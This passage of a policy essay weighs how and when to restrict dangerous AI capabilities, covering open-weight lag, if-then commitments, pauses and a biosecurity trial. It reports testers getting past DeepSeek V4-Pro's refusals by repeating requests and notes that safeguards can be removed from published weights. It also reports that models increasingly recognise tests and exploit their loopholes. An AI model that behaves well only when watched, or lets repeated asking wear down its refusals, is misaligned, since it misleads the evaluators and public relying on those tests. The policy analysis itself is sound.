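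The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how a safeguard can delay a defender. The company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines. Nobody knows how often this happens. Hugging Face still recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards, but advised defenders to have a tested model of their own in reserve.

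### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that users can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. A later law could stop companies from hosting the model or make some uses illegal, but it could not remove the copies on private machines.

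The last chance to reconsider therefore comes before the weights are published. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. During those 11 days it could still have withheld them if testers had found something alarming. Z.ai allowed itself more time with GLM-5.3, which it first gave only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so this window lasted roughly two months at most.

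Safeguards in published weights may still deter casual misuse, as Commey argues, even though an expert can remove them. But in AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused tasks only occasionally, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

A missed deadline is more serious here than in a lockdown, because a government can reimpose a lockdown but a published model cannot be withdrawn. Commey recommends tying release to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not otherwise install them. The window then ends when there is evidence that the milestones have been met, but it can drag on for as long as maintainers are overloaded, while other developers keep working.

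### How far behind open-weight models are

Once an open-weight model matches a restricted closed model, the restriction no longer keeps the capability from anyone who can run the open-weight one. AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones on cyber skills by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months.

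Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. But developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In August a joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

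A lag of four to seven months, counted from the launch of Glasswing, would have ended between early August and early November 2026. Open-weight developers may have needed longer to match Mythos Preview because it was an unusually large advance. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict how soon they would match it.

Commey also warns that the lag between release dates differs from the time an adversary needs. Some will steal a model or misuse a hosted one before any open-weight equivalent exists. Others will have to wait for enough hardware after publication, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3. For a well-equipped adversary, though, the lag is a reasonable upper limit on the time needed.

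If the substitute arrives on a fixed date instead of at random, the defenders' chance of finishing first is 1 − e^(−μL), where L is the lag in years, and extending the window beyond L does not raise it. Defenders who need six months on average have a 49% chance with a lag of four months and 69% with seven. Those who need three months on average have a 74% chance even with the four-month lag. A developer that restricts access to its own model has little control over the lag, but it can pay for people to check reports and write patches.

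## Whether to restrict AI capabilities before harm is shown

Giving defenders a head start is worthwhile only if the new model is dangerous, and developers and governments usually have to decide before anyone has measured the danger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

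More than 100 experts contributed to that assessment, which does not recommend particular policies. They found good evidence for some risks, such as AI's ability to find software flaws. For risks from future capabilities, they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice.

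In early 2020, health authorities could expect better fatality estimates within weeks. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that mature risk management for AI could take decades, as it has in other industries. Researchers may not get firm answers about some dangers until models that pose them exist.

### Restrictions that start with a test

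Karnofsky helped to develop "if-then commitments" and explained them in an earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A company or regulator commits to delaying the release or development of any model with a certain dangerous capability until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

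In the primer's main example, the tripwire is the ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model would have to give them a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. A developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get this help from it. The developer would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists were very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even keep it.

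People who expect dangerous models soon and people who don't expect them at all can both accept a tripwire, because until a model comes near it, the developer pays for little more than testing. But nobody could run the most informative test, in which novices try to make a real weapon with and without the model. Testers instead use harmless laboratory tasks or, more often, quick sets of questions. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire. If it passes, only a slower, more expensive trial can help determine whether it is dangerous.

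Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky recommends this kind of safety margin, but it burdens developers with safeguards before a model is shown to have the dangerous capability.

Critics complain that the commitments are vague and that companies judge their own compliance. Karnofsky accepts that the early versions are rough, but replies that the realistic alternative is almost no risk management until the science matures. He wants companies to treat their safety rules as they treat their products, releasing them early and then improving them. Laws are harder to revise, because each change reopens the political fight. He suggests that legislators could require companies to publish their practices and submit to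 outside audits, while leaving the details to the companies.

A company that can easily revise its rules can also weaken them, as critics accused Anthropic of doing with its promises about the next safety level. The Carnegie Endowment primer allows for an "escape clause" that lets a company stop complying if a developer without such commitments is close to building a more capable model, which is also when the temptation to drop a safeguard is greatest. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to hold against large commercial opportunities, and thinks they will eventually need regulation and probably international coordination to back them.

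### Building defences instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, since there is no record of similar events and no precise model of how one would happen. In their view, a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that do good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

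One such policy is to reduce the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor would pay for research into how criminals and terrorists actually use AI, require reports of failures, and count the evidence a policy produces as one of its benefits. They would also invest in resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong, for example by building early warning systems and encouraging software developers to use AI for defence. To guard against biological weapons, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which also hinders attackers who do not use AI. Karnofsky agrees that strict enough controls, for example on DNA synthesis, might prevent even someone with expert advice from making such weapons.

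A 2026 essay by the same authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists three features of an "extraordinary" intervention. It restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic had all three.

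Kapoor and Narayanan also expect such powers to grow. If competitors can match a restricted model within months, a government that wants to keep the capability scarce must restrict open-weight models next, and then access to hosted ones. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

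Kapoor and Narayanan's view is weakest on deliberate attacks. They acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new technology. Defenders often have to wait, as the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, at which the US government has a poor record. They reply that restrictions gain a few months at most, so the urgent task is to prepare for everyone having the capability. This is a good reason to strengthen defences during a restriction, but a weak reason to do without one. They also accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

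The two authors also want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. That fits badly with their cautious support for open model releases, since nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published.

### What a limited pause can achieve

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends slowing AI development in the 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith argues that learning to make AI safe takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios, developers who do not slow down will build systems that kill or disempower everyone. Societies should therefore at least be able to slow down, and even limited or temporary success could make a large difference.

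Delay could also mean more deaths, because a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might prevent many. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe enough. The reduction needed ranges from 0.1 percentage points for someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival to 1 percentage point for someone concerned with people alive today.

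This calculation depends on how fast the risk is falling. A year's delay is worthwhile if safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 17% in that time, but another year of the same work achieves nothing if research has stalled with the risk at 20%. In the earlier model of waiting with no fixed end, the value of waiting depended in the same way on the chance of getting an answer. Carlsmith therefore warns against refusing to lift a restriction until there is a formal proof of safety.

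The philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that a delay of more than a few years is rarely worthwhile. He considers only people alive today and uses a death rate of 2.5% a year. Carlsmith thinks that rate is too high and that leaving out future generations is a serious moral omission.

Many people reject restraint because they expect rivals to carry on. They often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives an example of what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each country has good reason to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing then lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is racing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival is holding back. The reasoning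 fails if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, because that side will race regardless.

Each country would also need to check that the other had stopped. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but they would struggle to find a small team working on better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, the same project would need less than seven months. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but with estimates this far apart, it is very uncertain how long a pause could hold.

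Carlsmith also worries that a body strong enough to enforce an international pause could abuse its power, and that authoritarian countries could use the time to catch up. Both objections are stronger against a pause of decades than against one of a few years. Carlsmith expects the first extra years of safety research to be the most valuable, and thinks a large coalition could probably hold a pause for a few years by controlling computing power.

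### Keeping the ability to restrict

Governments can also prepare now and decide later. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, base this advice on four premises:

1. AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
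4. The institutions to provide it take years to build.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing for it. That means hiring experts, testing models, requiring companies to report on their most advanced systems, protecting whistleblowers, and helping companies guard their models against theft.

One advantage of waiting is that detailed rules become outdated quickly. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set such definitions, since it can update them faster than a legislature.

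An agency with new powers may look for occasions to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of what they propose helps governments learn about AI, and that elected officials can supervise it. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, which a government could use to punish a company it disliked. This answers much of the objection, but officials who learn that a model is dangerous still need a lawful way to stop it. In June 2026 the US government had to fall back on export controls.

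Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI while they prepare. He lists 15 developments that would weaken that ability, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but running it takes only a few. A developer that has trained a dangerous model cannot prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models, which means acting before anyone can test them.

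He adds that nobody can tell when the last opportunity will pass, so governments should act early. They could track AI chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and develop monitoring that rival countries would trust.

An invisible deadline justifies early action at any time but gives no basis for deciding when the precautions can end. Barnett responds that these steps do not halt AI development and impose a relatively small burden today. That is a fair description of counting chips, but he also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so that they would have to rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would restrict buyers from the first day, so it needs its own review date or a stated condition for ending it.

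### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

An AI model, unlike a virus, may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A clean record is then weaker evidence of safety than the rule of three implies. The rule would normally put the risk below 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 tests without harmful behaviour. But if the model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 are evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, the tests give no bound, and the testers may not know how many it recognised.

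Restraint by a single AI developer protects people less than restraint by a single country does in an epidemic. A country that closes its schools slows infection among its own population even if its neighbours keep theirs open, but a developer that holds back a model does not protect anyone from a competitor's equivalent.

AI is easier to control than an epidemic in two other ways. An epidemic grows unless somebody acts, whereas a new model exists only because a company decided to train it. The company can also apply for approval and pay for tests, as a drug maker does, so licensing of medicines or aircraft is often a better comparison. Carlsmith thinks a similar system could work within one country, with companies presenting evidence of safety to a regulator that builds no AI itself. It would be much harder between rival countries, because the evidence would reveal trade secrets and there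 is no neutral body that both sides would trust with them.

A medicine also keeps the same ingredients after approval, while a model may gain abilities from new tools, better instructions or further training.

### What a negative result shows about later models

Evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work goes out of date quickly, as the best test so far shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial measured their capabilities rather than their safeguards.

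Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through almost every procedure, but none of the differences in success rates was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

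The trial was too small to answer its main question because the work proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

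The result still suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, and that very large effects on a typical task were unlikely. It is weaker evidence about people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university-level biology may benefit more, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

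It also does not justify removing safeguards from later models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their findings to estimate "worst-case frontier risk". They published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by then newer systems designed for biology were making fewer errors. The review also describes a 2026 study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. In June, *ABC-Bench* (2026) reported that leading models matched or exceeded human experts on tasks combining biology and software. One model had also written and run a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Such automation could remove some of the manual difficulty that held back the novices in the trial.

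If a model gives dangerous help in a trial, later and more capable models probably can too unless their developers prevent it, but if it gives no such help, that is only weak evidence about its successors. A regulator that relies on a negative result should therefore record which models were tested and arrange for researchers to repeat the trial. Sending results to the regulator as soon as a trial ends would also help, since AI can advance a lot in six months.

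### A date or a finding for AI

Such rapid change is a reason for short time limits. A rule based on last year's training costs or test scores may already cover the wrong models, and an expiry date forces legislators to review it. Carlsmith also mentions sunset clauses as a way to stop the institutions that enforce a pause from becoming entrenched. Rival countries may accept a fixed end date more readily than one that depends on evidence, because they could agree that the pause was over without showing each other how their models work. They would still have to check that both were observing the pause.

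But if a time limit expires before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, the public is exposed to an untested model. Under an if-then commitment, a model with dangerous capabilities stays off the market until its safeguards are ready, however long that takes. Carlsmith similarly prefers conditions that apply again at each new level of capability over a single pause after which the race resumes. A condition works only if developers have a realistic way to meet it, though. If the regulator has too few testers, a model can wait months to be examined, which is one practical reason to build testing capacity early.

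A government can combine a time limit with an evidence requirement by applying the first to the rule and the second to the models restricted under it. The rule, including the capability threshold and officials' power to enforce it, could lapse after a year unless legislators renewed it. Each model would stay restricted until it passed the current test. The law would have to state what happens to those models if the rule lapses, because otherwise a missed vote could lift the restrictions on all of them on the same day.

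Even a good test can become irrelevant as other projects advance. Carlsmith notes that the standard for approval may have to change if unapproved projects are catching up. If an equivalent model were available with open weights, there would be little reason to hold back one that had never passed the test.
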